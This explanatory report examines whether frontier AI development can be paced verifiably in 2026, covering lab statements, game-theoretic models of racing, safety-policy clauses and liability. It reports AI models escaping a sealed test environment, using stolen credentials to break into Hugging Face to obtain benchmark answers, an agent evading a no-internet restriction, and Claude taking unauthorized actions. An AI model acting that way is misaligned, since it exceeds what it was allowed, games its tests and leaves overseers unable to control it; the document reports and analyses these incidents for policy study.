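# Can frontier AI be slowed verifiably when the companies being slowed run the mechanism?

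## The calls to slow frontier AI and the parts a slowdown needs

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and frontier companies train models at or near that level. The best known outside China are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. For years they competed mostly on speed. During 2026 the heads of several of them began to argue publicly that the whole field should advance more slowly, and they offered to supply much of what a slowdown would need, including data, desks for inspectors and suggestions for the rules. The offer is useful because hardly anyone else can provide these things, but it is awkward because the slowdown would restrain the companies providing them.

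### Pacing, pausing, self-improvement and verification

Pacing means deliberately slowing the rate at which frontier AI grows more capable, without stopping development. A company would be pacing if it could release a much stronger model every three months but took six instead and used the extra time for safety work. A pause is a temporary stop to a defined kind of development. For example, a rule might bar anyone from starting a training run above a certain size before next January, while work on existing models continues.

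Advocates of pacing insist on the difference, but they do not all define pacing in the same way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes it as companies taking "adequate time to align and safeguard their models", with outside evaluators to confirm that they did. (To align a model is to make its goals and behaviour match what its developers intend.) *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group, defines it as moderating the time at which developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified capability level. An outsider could in principle check whether a company kept to the second definition, because it includes a capability level and a date, whereas someone would have to judge whether the time a company took was "adequate".

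Recursive self-improvement is AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building their successors, so that progress accelerates. For example, a model writes much of the code for training the next model, which then writes better code sooner. Writers also use this term in different ways. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserve it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, which they say AI has not yet achieved. Three months later, Amodei used it for something already starting to happen across the industry. A rule that took effect "when recursive self-improvement begins" would apply immediately under Amodei's definition, but possibly not for years under Favaro and Clark's.

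Verification means checking whether a party is keeping an agreement without relying on that party's word. If a company writes that it has stopped a training run, an inspector might be able to verify the claim by reading the electricity meter at the company's data centre, provided the inspector chose the day and knew what the meter should show.

### From June to September 2026

Proposals to slow AI predate 2026. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest training runs. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposed a scheme that same year in which failing a test for dangerous capabilities would trigger a pause. People outside the AI companies wrote most of these proposals, but in 2026 the companies themselves began to lead the argument.

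Favaro and Clark's essay came first, and Scientific American dates it to 4 June. They wrote it for the Anthropic Institute, an arm of Anthropic, and much of their evidence came from inside the company. By May 2026 Anthropic's model, Claude, was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that went into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark concede that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Anthropic also gives each new model the same exercise of speeding up code that trains a small AI model. Claude's average speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026; a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In a separate experiment on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, Claude agents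 closed 97 per cent of the performance gap, while two human researchers closed about 23 per cent in a week. That result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models, and people still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric.

The essay's closing policy passage says Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Favaro and Clark acknowledge that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, that their inputs have many ordinary uses, and that whoever carries on in secret while the rest stop could take the lead. States have built inspection regimes for difficult technologies before, and the essay cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but those regimes took decades. One company could pause alone immediately, but Favaro and Clark think that would mostly change who is in front.

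In July the subject became a practical concern. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) summarizes OpenAI's disclosure. The company was testing two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research system, on a cybersecurity benchmark inside a sealed environment. The models broke out and found a previously unknown software flaw that gave them access to the open internet. To get the answers to the test, they used stolen credentials and further exploits to enter the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to law enforcement several days before OpenAI connected the activity with its own testing.

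Accounts differ on what OpenAI then stopped. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Semafor reported that OpenAI had halted training of only the model involved. OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Nolan that it had deactivated and encrypted an internal prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. These accounts could all be true, but they describe pauses of quite different sizes. Several outside safety experts thought the episode might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company has promised to pause development until it has better controls. At the end of July, OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. The company had written the threshold, held most of the evidence on whether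 it had been crossed, and was the only party whose finding would trigger the promised pause.

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared on 28 July, signed entirely by employees of frontier companies. Stan (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and the software developer Simon Willison later counted 1,324. They include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. The signatories wrote that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down by itself, and that the world lacks the tools to pace the frontier as a whole. Their only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop those "technical and governance" tools.

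The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down now, and they named no limit, date or body to run the effort. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing later, not a pause. Some individuals went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", and John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. Mark Zuckerberg, whose own chief scientist at Meta had signed, disagreed in the *Wall Street Journal*, arguing against keeping superintelligence in the hands of a few institutions.

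By early September the calls to slow down had become sharper. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Days later, on 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for writing it. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was that the Hugging Face incident had persuaded him that a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned than OpenAI's, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a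 persistent network of hijacked machines.

His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside assessors continuing access like an employee's. Amodei's example is METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The team checks whether the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, reports incidents, and helps to assess the alignment of finished models and of the training process. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, without waiting for others, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the rest.
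2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei notes that some useful forms of this are legally difficult and need government support.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach terms with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, and take seriously how hard compliance would be to check.

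The replies came within hours. Altman said that OpenAI had been discussing the matter for weeks and, when it came to embedded evaluators, "we will do the same" (Day, 2026, *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*). Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the details needed refining but the "direction is correct" (Hindustan Times, 2026, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). Of the three, only Altman promised to act, and only on the first step. He also told staff that OpenAI was considering slowing development, and the company had just delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen safeguards (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). In November Amodei published a second essay, which added a speed limit (a required wait before a new frontier model may help to build the next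 one), and OpenAI published its own statement on limits.

### Why 2026 and not 2023

When others proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei questioned what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of serious deception or cyberattacks, so studying them to learn about the alignment of powerful AI would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that matter, and researchers can examine how and why. He now thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong, if the companies spent it on alignment.

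The argument holds up reasonably well, but it depends on today's models resembling the dangerous ones closely enough for the lessons to transfer, and on companies spending the extra time on alignment. A company that trained more slowly but moved its best researchers to product work would be slowing down by any measure of capability, with no benefit to safety.

Amodei also had a second, more recent objection. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, notes that as late as January 2026 Amodei thought slowing was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. Having better models to study does not address that problem. Amodei's answer is the third step of the plan, which is the step furthest from anyone's control. Puel describes the measures Anthropic took on its own as modest.

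### The working parts

Suppose three frontier companies each agree to advance the capability of their best model by no more than a fixed amount each year. They would still have to do most of the work needed to carry out that agreement.

Each company gives up revenue and risks its lead, so each needs a reason to join. "Capability" has no natural unit, so the three must choose a quantity to measure, perhaps test scores or training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), and then set a limit on it. Somebody has to verify that they keep to the limit, and has to be able to see models that never become products, since a company could keep its strongest system for internal use. The three also need legal permission, because antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition, and a joint promise to improve their products more slowly looks much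 like such an agreement. If one of them leaves when it pulls ahead, only an authority with the power to compel can bring it back. Meanwhile, a fourth company that never signed will be catching up, so the agreement needs a rule for outsiders. It also has to settle when the limit starts and ends, which Favaro and Clark divide into what triggers a pause, what lifts it, and who adjudicates.

Most of these jobs have candidates. Amodei's evaluators are one, and another is the "Frontier AI Standards Body" that Hassabis proposed in July, which would test models before release. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes it as funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government, with voluntary reviews that could later become binding rules.

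| Part | Who would supply it under current proposals |
|---|---|
| Reason to join | Each company, on condition that its rivals slow down too (Anthropic) |
| Measured quantity | The companies, from their own models and records |
| Limit | Frontier companies in democratic countries, acting together (Amodei) |
| Verifier | Evaluators whom each company lets in (Amodei); an industry-funded standards body for tests before release (Hassabis) |
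| Legal permission | The US government |
| Authority that can compel | The US government |
| Rule for outsiders | Democratic governments, by negotiation (Amodei) and by controls on chips (Amodei in July) |
| Trigger and release | Unsettled; for now, each company's own safety policy |

### Who holds the evidence, and who gains from speed

A regulated firm nearly always knows more about its business than the regulator does. Regulation can still work if the regulator has the power to demand the information it needs and wants the rule kept. Under the proposed slowdown, the companies would supply the measurements, grant the access and often shape the rules, and each would gain from low measurements, narrow access or loose rules. The US government has the power to correct for this, but it also gains when American companies move fast. The companies' errors and the government's tolerance of them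 would therefore both tend to make the slowdown look bigger than it is.

The June essay illustrates how measurement works now. Almost everything the public knows about the pace of self-improvement inside Anthropic comes from Anthropic. In one published series, on how often Claude completes coding tasks, another Claude model does the grading. Nothing suggests that the numbers are wrong, and the essay acknowledges several weaknesses in them. But they were published when nothing depended on the result. A company selling AI has some reason to prefer high numbers, and under a limit it would have a strong reason to prefer low ones.

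The government rejected a pause in September, when the Treasury said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Yet the government had intervened twice that summer. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and Nolan reported that OpenAI had to delay the general release of GPT-5.6 and offer limited access in tiers. Officials conceded in private that they could not stay entirely hands-off, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). These episodes show that Washington can hold up a release when it wants to. They are much weaker evidence that it can control the pace of development, because self-improvement happens inside the company, before any release.

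An agreement run by the companies it is meant to slow could fail in two ways. One company might cheat on a strict limit, or all of them might comply with a limit too loose to slow them. Rivals have strong reason to expose a cheat, and good verification would help them do it. Rivals and verification offer little protection against a loose limit, because every company benefits from it and inspections would find no violations.

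The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes the most forceful case against the companies. He believes Amodei is sincere but distrusts his plan because every part of it suits Anthropic. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent for embedded evaluators, but Karpf points out that supervisors sit inside banks only because the government requires it and backs the requirement with heavy fines. Karpf seems right about the precedent, but his point is less fair to the plan as a whole, since Amodei does ask governments to make evaluators compulsory for other companies. The remaining dispute is over who writes the requirement. Karpf objects that Amodei would have the state impose Anthropic's existing practices on everyone. The companies' best reply is that they know things about these systems that no agency knows yet, and that waiting for the state to learn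 them uses up the time a slowdown is meant to provide.

### Being allowed, being able to prove it, and wanting to

Much of the public argument conflates whether the companies want to slow down, whether they could prove that they had, and whether the law lets them agree to it. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two are met. Three companies that sincerely want to slow down and have perfect inspectors might still break antitrust law by agreeing on a limit. With a legal exemption but no inspectors, they could legally coordinate, but the public couldn't tell what they were coordinating.

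On permission, Amodei's text concedes that parts of the plan are legally difficult. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Their charge is about the companies' motives, which is a separate question from whether the law is a real obstacle.

The largest gap that the companies themselves admit is in proving a slowdown. The signatories of the July letter said that the tools to do this do not exist, and embedded evaluators would not fill the gap by themselves. The evaluators' first task is to check a company against its own safety commitments, and they will have no shared number to check until the companies adopt a common limit.

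Most of what the industry produced between June and September bears only on whether the companies want to slow down, and much of it required little of them. A signature or a three-word post commits nobody to anything. Delaying Astra did involve a sacrifice, as does giving outsiders the access an employee has. But Karpf observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public offering. The most specific pledge on record is still the one in the June essay, to slow down if others verifiably do. It requires nothing of Anthropic until someone builds a way to verify this, which the Anthropic Institute has promised to help with.

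## Why companies hesitate to slow down alone

Anthropic pledged in June to slow down if its rivals verifiably do the same. The pledge matters only if Anthropic would still want to slow down after its rivals had done so. That depends on what each company gains from each combination of choices. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, offers a way to write down those gains and work out what each company would choose.

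The table shows illustrative payoffs for two frontier companies that can each either slow down or race. Game theorists label the four possible payoffs T, R, P and S, for temptation, reward, punishment and sucker. A payoff covers everything the company cares about, including the risk of catastrophe as well as revenue and prestige.

| This company | Its rival | Payoff | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
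|---|---|---|---|---|
| races | slows | T | 5 | 4 |
| slows | slows | R | 3 | 5 |
| races | races | P | 1 | 2 |
| slows | races | S | 0 | 0 |

### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

In a prisoner's dilemma, a company does best by racing while its rival slows down, second best if both slow down, third best if both race, and worst by slowing down alone. If these outcomes are worth 5, 3, 1 and 0, for example, each company gets more by racing whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although both could have had 3. Axios applied the term to the frontier companies in July, and the open letter's phrase "intense competitive pressure" fits it.

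In an assurance game, R > T. The company would rather slow down together than win alone, perhaps because it doubts that anyone could control what the winner of a fast race would build. Slowing alone is still its worst outcome, so its choice depends on what it expects the rival to do. Let p be the probability it gives to the rival slowing down. Slowing is then worth pR + (1−p)S on average and racing is worth pT + (1−p)P. Slowing is at least as good when

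p ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

With the numbers in the table, the threshold is 2/(1 + 2), or two thirds. A company that is only 60 per cent sure its rival will slow down will race, even if both would prefer to slow down.

The more rivals a company has, the harder it is to be confident that all of them will slow down. The five best-known frontier companies outside China have four rivals each. If a single company racing ahead is enough to spoil the slowdown, and the companies decide independently, each must be about 90 per cent sure of every rival to be roughly two-thirds sure of all four (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Mark Zuckerberg's public opposition makes it difficult to be that sure of Meta.

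Taken at face value, the companies' statements describe an assurance game, in which each company would slow down if it were confident that the others would too. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a company would race even if it were certain its rival would slow down, so it could not sincerely make Anthropic's June pledge. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman quickly promised to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators, which also looks like behavior in an assurance game.

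But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same things. In both columns of the table, a company that intends to race does better if its rival slows down, so it has a reason to sound cooperative. The economist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that in assurance games, when a player gains from being believed whatever it plans to do, the other player learns nothing from its announcement. Actions that require a company to give something up are better evidence of what it intends.

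The design of a pacing agreement depends on whether the companies are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, companies need good information about each other, and once p is above the threshold they slow down out of self-interest. In a prisoner's dilemma, even perfect information doesn't change what companies do unless a breach has consequences. Inspectors without penalties would therefore be enough only if the companies really have the preferences they profess.

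### How quickly someone must discover a breach

Repeating the game can create consequences for racing. Suppose the two companies in the prisoner's dilemma choose every month whether to slow down or race. Each slows down until it discovers that the other has been racing, then races permanently. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a company gives to next month's payoff relative to this month's. δ may be low because the company is impatient or doubts that the game will continue. Let k be the detection lag, the number of months between a breach and its discovery.

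A company that keeps the agreement gets R every month, which is worth R/(1−δ) in total. A company that cheats from the start gets T for k months and P ever after, worth

(T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k) / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both totals by (1−δ) and rearranging shows that keeping the agreement pays when

δ^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The numerator on the right is what a company gains each month by cheating undetected. The denominator is how far its payoff falls when the other company finds out. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right side is one half. If δ is 0.9 a month, δ⁶ is 0.53 and δ⁷ is 0.48, so the other company must discover the cheating within six months. If δ is 0.8, it must do so within three. Inspectors or hardware monitors would have to detect cheating at least that fast.

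S does not appear in the formula because the honest company's losses don't affect whether the other company cheats. But being cheated for months may ruin the honest company, and that risk affects whether it signs. So a company that expects to keep its word should want a shorter lag than the formula requires.

The formula also assumes that a company will punish a rival's breach by returning to racing. The threat is believable in the sense that, once cooperation has ended, each company does best to race if the other is racing. But carrying it out restarts the race that both companies wanted to avoid. The injured company may therefore prefer to overlook a small breach, and a rival that expects this has less reason to fear getting caught.

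### When a short lead settles the race

The calculation assumes that a month of cheating is always worth the same and that there is always time left to punish it. Recursive self-improvement undermines both assumptions, because a company that gets ahead can use its better models to get further ahead.

Some of the pressure comes from the faster pace of progress. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If one month now contains as much progress as two did then, a δ of 0.9 becomes 0.81, and the longest tolerable delay in discovering cheating falls from six months to three. If the growing lead also makes cheating more valuable, raising T from 5 to 9, the right side of the condition rises to three quarters,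 and cheating must be discovered within one month.

No formula of this kind helps once a company can gain a decisive lead before the others detect its breach. If rivals can't catch up with a company that is four months ahead, they have no threat left to make when they discover the breach in the fifth month. Breaches then have to be detected in less time than it takes to win, however patient the companies are.

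But faster self-improvement may also make winning less attractive by raising the chance that the winner loses control of its own system. If racing alone yields 5 with probability 1−q and a catastrophe worth 0 with probability q, then T = 5(1−q), which drops below an R of 3 only when q exceeds 40 per cent. A comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) puts Amodei's public estimates of the risk of catastrophe at around 15 to 25 per cent. Even at 25 per cent, T is 3.75, still above R. Nobody knows the real payoffs, and a joint slowdown would also carry some risk, but the example shows how someone could sincerely fear AI and still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

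The same commenter also gives a non-financial reason to race. If a company thinks things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if it wins the race and 60 per cent if a rival does, then by its own estimate stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. This reasoning is coherent, but every company can believe it about itself, and they can't all be right.

### *Racing to the Precipice* and later models

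The best-known formal model of such a race is *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman wrote at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2013. In the model, several teams try to build a transformative AI first. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and some maximum μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so taking more care slows a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1−s.

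A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1−e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, the team considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), capped at 1, where e is the enmity between teams. More teams and more enmity both lower safety. If there are two teams and everyone knows both capabilities, a leader who is ahead by Δ can choose a safety level of at most Δ/e, again capped at 1. At any higher level, the follower would do better by cutting its own safety far enough to win.

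With e = 1 and μ = 2, two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's both choose full safety, and the chance of disaster is zero. If each team knows only its own capability, the chance is one in three. If each knows both capabilities, the chance averages about 42 per cent, because teams that find themselves almost level cut safety to almost nothing.

This result is a problem for anyone who hopes openness will calm the race, since a pacing mechanism would collect the information that tells companies how close they are to each other. But the model covers only information about the teams' positions, because its teams have no agreement to comply with. An inspector could avoid much of the hazard by reporting whether a company had stayed within a limit without revealing how good its models were, provided the limit was not itself a capability score.

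In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager found that information about rivals does not always increase the danger. One possible reason is that rivals may learn from disclosure that the race is close, but they may also learn that one of them is far ahead, and a leader who knows it has a comfortable lead can be more careful.

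*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which a responsible company attracts staff and customers and its rivals copy it to keep up. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice brought them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. If he is right, a cautious company gets some reward for its caution, and S is less bad than the table suggests. He admits that the method works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the field.

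Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards a standard of safety he considers "woefully inadequate". A model by Mckay Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), gives this argument some support. In the model, competitors divide their spending between safety and performance. Subsidizing a competitor that is much more safety-conscious than the others typically makes everyone safer, but subsidizing one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often makes things worse. If the same holds for Anthropic, whether its lead helps would depend on how much more careful it is than OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and nobody has a good measure of that.

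### What the companies did when they slowed down

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed some of their own work without any agreement, which shows that companies can sometimes tolerate slowing down alone. It therefore matters what these two gave up and why.

OpenAI slowed down first. Its own account, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it ran smaller tests. New monitoring took up roughly 20 per cent of the computing power used by the monitored activity, and OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research.

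The new controls soon failed. On 20 September, an agent on an information-search test that was supposed to have no internet access used a service for looking up internet addresses to send queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI disclosed this five days later and stopped training its most advanced models for the second time in under three months, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. It required confirmation that it had closed the gap, and further attempts to break the system, before training could restart.

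Training resumed on 1 October, so the September pause lasted at most eleven days. OpenAI did not tell the public about the restart until 23 October, three weeks later, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That delay was much shorter than the six months in the earlier example, but OpenAI had no reason to hide this restart and chose to disclose it.

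Anthropic disclosed on 1 September that it had paused some training environments after Claude took unauthorized actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and that product teams stopped developing new features.

All of these pauses followed incidents at the company that paused. A company whose agents are breaking into other people's systems has good reason to stop and fix the problem whatever its rivals do, so the pauses are weak evidence about the dilemma. But Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry credited the July letter. One of them, a commentator known as Roon whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, asked for the next pause to come "proactively".

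On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the initial stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January. The company was also moving more than 100 technical staff from frontier work to projects including alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

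Anthropic's six-week delay is the best evidence so far that a frontier company will slow down alone. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. But according to the LessWrong commenter, OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time to its own safety problems that autumn. If so, Anthropic lost less ground to its closest rival than six weeks suggests, and its delay was closer to tacit matching than to slowing down alone. The delay also shows how long a company can slow down without an agreement, which so far is a matter of weeks.

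Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, arguing that pacing should give safety work "enough time" rather than impose a fixed delay. By her standard, the end date of a slowdown should depend on the safety work, as Anthropic's is meant to. But the company alone decides whether the safety work has had enough time, while its competitors continue.

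### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Frontier companies publish safety policies that set out which capabilities require which precautions. Several of these policies allow the company to loosen its precautions if competitors do not take them too.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that contains the "Critical" threshold, allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The company said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework.

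Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025 version) says, more vaguely, that Google's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones.

Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had a clause much like OpenAI's that allowed lower safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic promised that it would then press the US government to regulate. In February 2026 the company went further and removed its commitment to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the company's explanation that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic's delay in November, nine months after it removed the commitment, was therefore voluntary.

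These clauses protect a company from the payoff S. They are reasonable in principle, since few companies would keep a promise to slow down whatever anyone else does. But each company judges its rivals' conduct for itself, usually without seeing inside them. If OpenAI mistakenly concludes that Google has dropped a safeguard and loosens its own, Google then has a real reason to follow. OpenAI's requirement to confirm and announce the change protects against such a spiral. Removing a commitment in advance, as Anthropic did, requires no evidence about any particular rival.

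### Sacks's argument that the companies can just slow down

David Sacks, who was the White House AI and crypto czar until March and chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, thinks the dilemma is largely an excuse. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his reply to Amodei and Altman. Sacks wrote that their two companies are the frontier, so if they want to avoid superintelligence, they need only agree not to build it. He told them to stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop asking for an approval process that would supersede product liability. He thinks liability and market pressure already discipline the companies.

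华尔街见闻's *AI巨头喊放慢，是在跟美国政府讨价还价*, a Chinese financial site's summary of an interview with Sacks, reports that he sees the market as a duopoly, with Anthropic and OpenAI ahead in market share, revenue growth and capability. He argues that the two companies have a basic duty to make their products safe and shouldn't use safety to bargain with the government.

His argument is partly right. No law stops a company from slowing down alone, and the events of the autumn showed that both companies could withstand a brief slowdown. The duopoly also supports his argument, because a company with one serious rival needs to be only two thirds sure that the rival will slow down too, while a company with four would need to be 90 per cent sure of each.

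The payoffs also support his point about liability. Suppose a company that races pays L in damages on average, and one that slows pays nothing. Racing is then worth T−L if the rival slows and P−L if the rival races. Slowing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does once L exceeds both T−R and P−S, so in the prisoner's dilemma above L must be greater than 2. A sufficiently strict liability rule would end the dilemma without any agreement, inspector or antitrust waiver. Constantin notes that the European Union will apply a stricter rule from 9 December, when it begins treating standalone software as a product under strict liability, which means that victims need not prove fault.

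It is hard to make L large enough for the harms that worry Amodei. A company can't pay more than it owns, so beyond that point a worse catastrophe costs it nothing extra. Courts also act after the damage, and a rule about products fits poorly with a model that a company uses only internally to build the next one. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want to keep existing liability in full but say it is not enough by itself. Sacks also suggests that the companies simply agree not to build superintelligence. If the two companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, though, each would still want to break the agreement, and it would be the kind of agreement between rivals that gets the most antitrust scrutiny.

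Sacks also suspects the companies of wanting rules that entrench them. Amodei had already answered that charge in August, saying that Anthropic tries to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" (Fortune, 2026). Even if it does, a slowdown that holds every company back equally also keeps them in the same order. Karpf describes Anthropic as currently winning the race. For the leader, R includes staying in front. A company in fourth place would give up its chance to overtake, so it could refuse to join without caring less about safety.

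### What revenue and shareholders change

The faster a company's revenue grows with each new model, the more a given delay costs. In June R&D World reported that Anthropic expected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion, up from $4.8 billion in the first. If, as an extreme case, all of that growth came from newer models and continued at the same rate, a six-week delay would leave revenue on any given date about 30 per cent lower than it would have been. The true cost of Anthropic's delay is surely smaller, since the company went on selling its current models and much of its growth came from new customers.

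Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. A listed company has to explain a delay to shareholders who may have bought on the promise of growth. Karpf notes that Anthropic was boasting of a potential $30 trillion market. Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, looked at OpenAI's August pause and found it hard to imagine a listed company doing the same without a strong market reaction.

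Investors showed no sign of punishing Anthropic when it slowed down. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent, to $106.45, on the day Amodei announced the delay. One day's trading is weak evidence, since the company had been listed for less than two weeks and the rise may have had nothing to do with the announcement, but it does count against the claim that investors will punish any slowdown. They might react differently to a delay of a year, or to one that let a competitor release a clearly better model.

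Going public may even make a promise to slow down slightly more believable, because American securities law penalizes companies that mislead investors about important facts. But the law helps only if someone can tell whether the company's statement is true. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the six weeks on post-training, the later training that refines a model's abilities and behaviour. If so, Amodei's statement about pretraining would be accurate, but Anthropic's models might improve as fast as before.

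## What would be limited, and how it would be measured

An agreement could restrict the training run that produces a model, the company's internal use of the finished model, the model's public release, or the use of AI to build more AI. A frontier model passes through several stages before customers see it, and restricting one stage leaves the company free to work harder on the others. Most limits have this weakness, including a promise that covers only pretraining.

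### Why a limit on release is not enough

Release is the easiest stage to check, since anyone with an account can see which models are on sale. Anthropic has already paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, which detect and block harmful requests, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. But a company could release nothing for a year and still finish much further ahead, because its unreleased models can write training code and run experiments for their successors.

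A company could comply fully with a limit on release alone by keeping its models internal, which would not slow it down. On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Axios also reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release the strongest of these models, and that staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. According to Axios, Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

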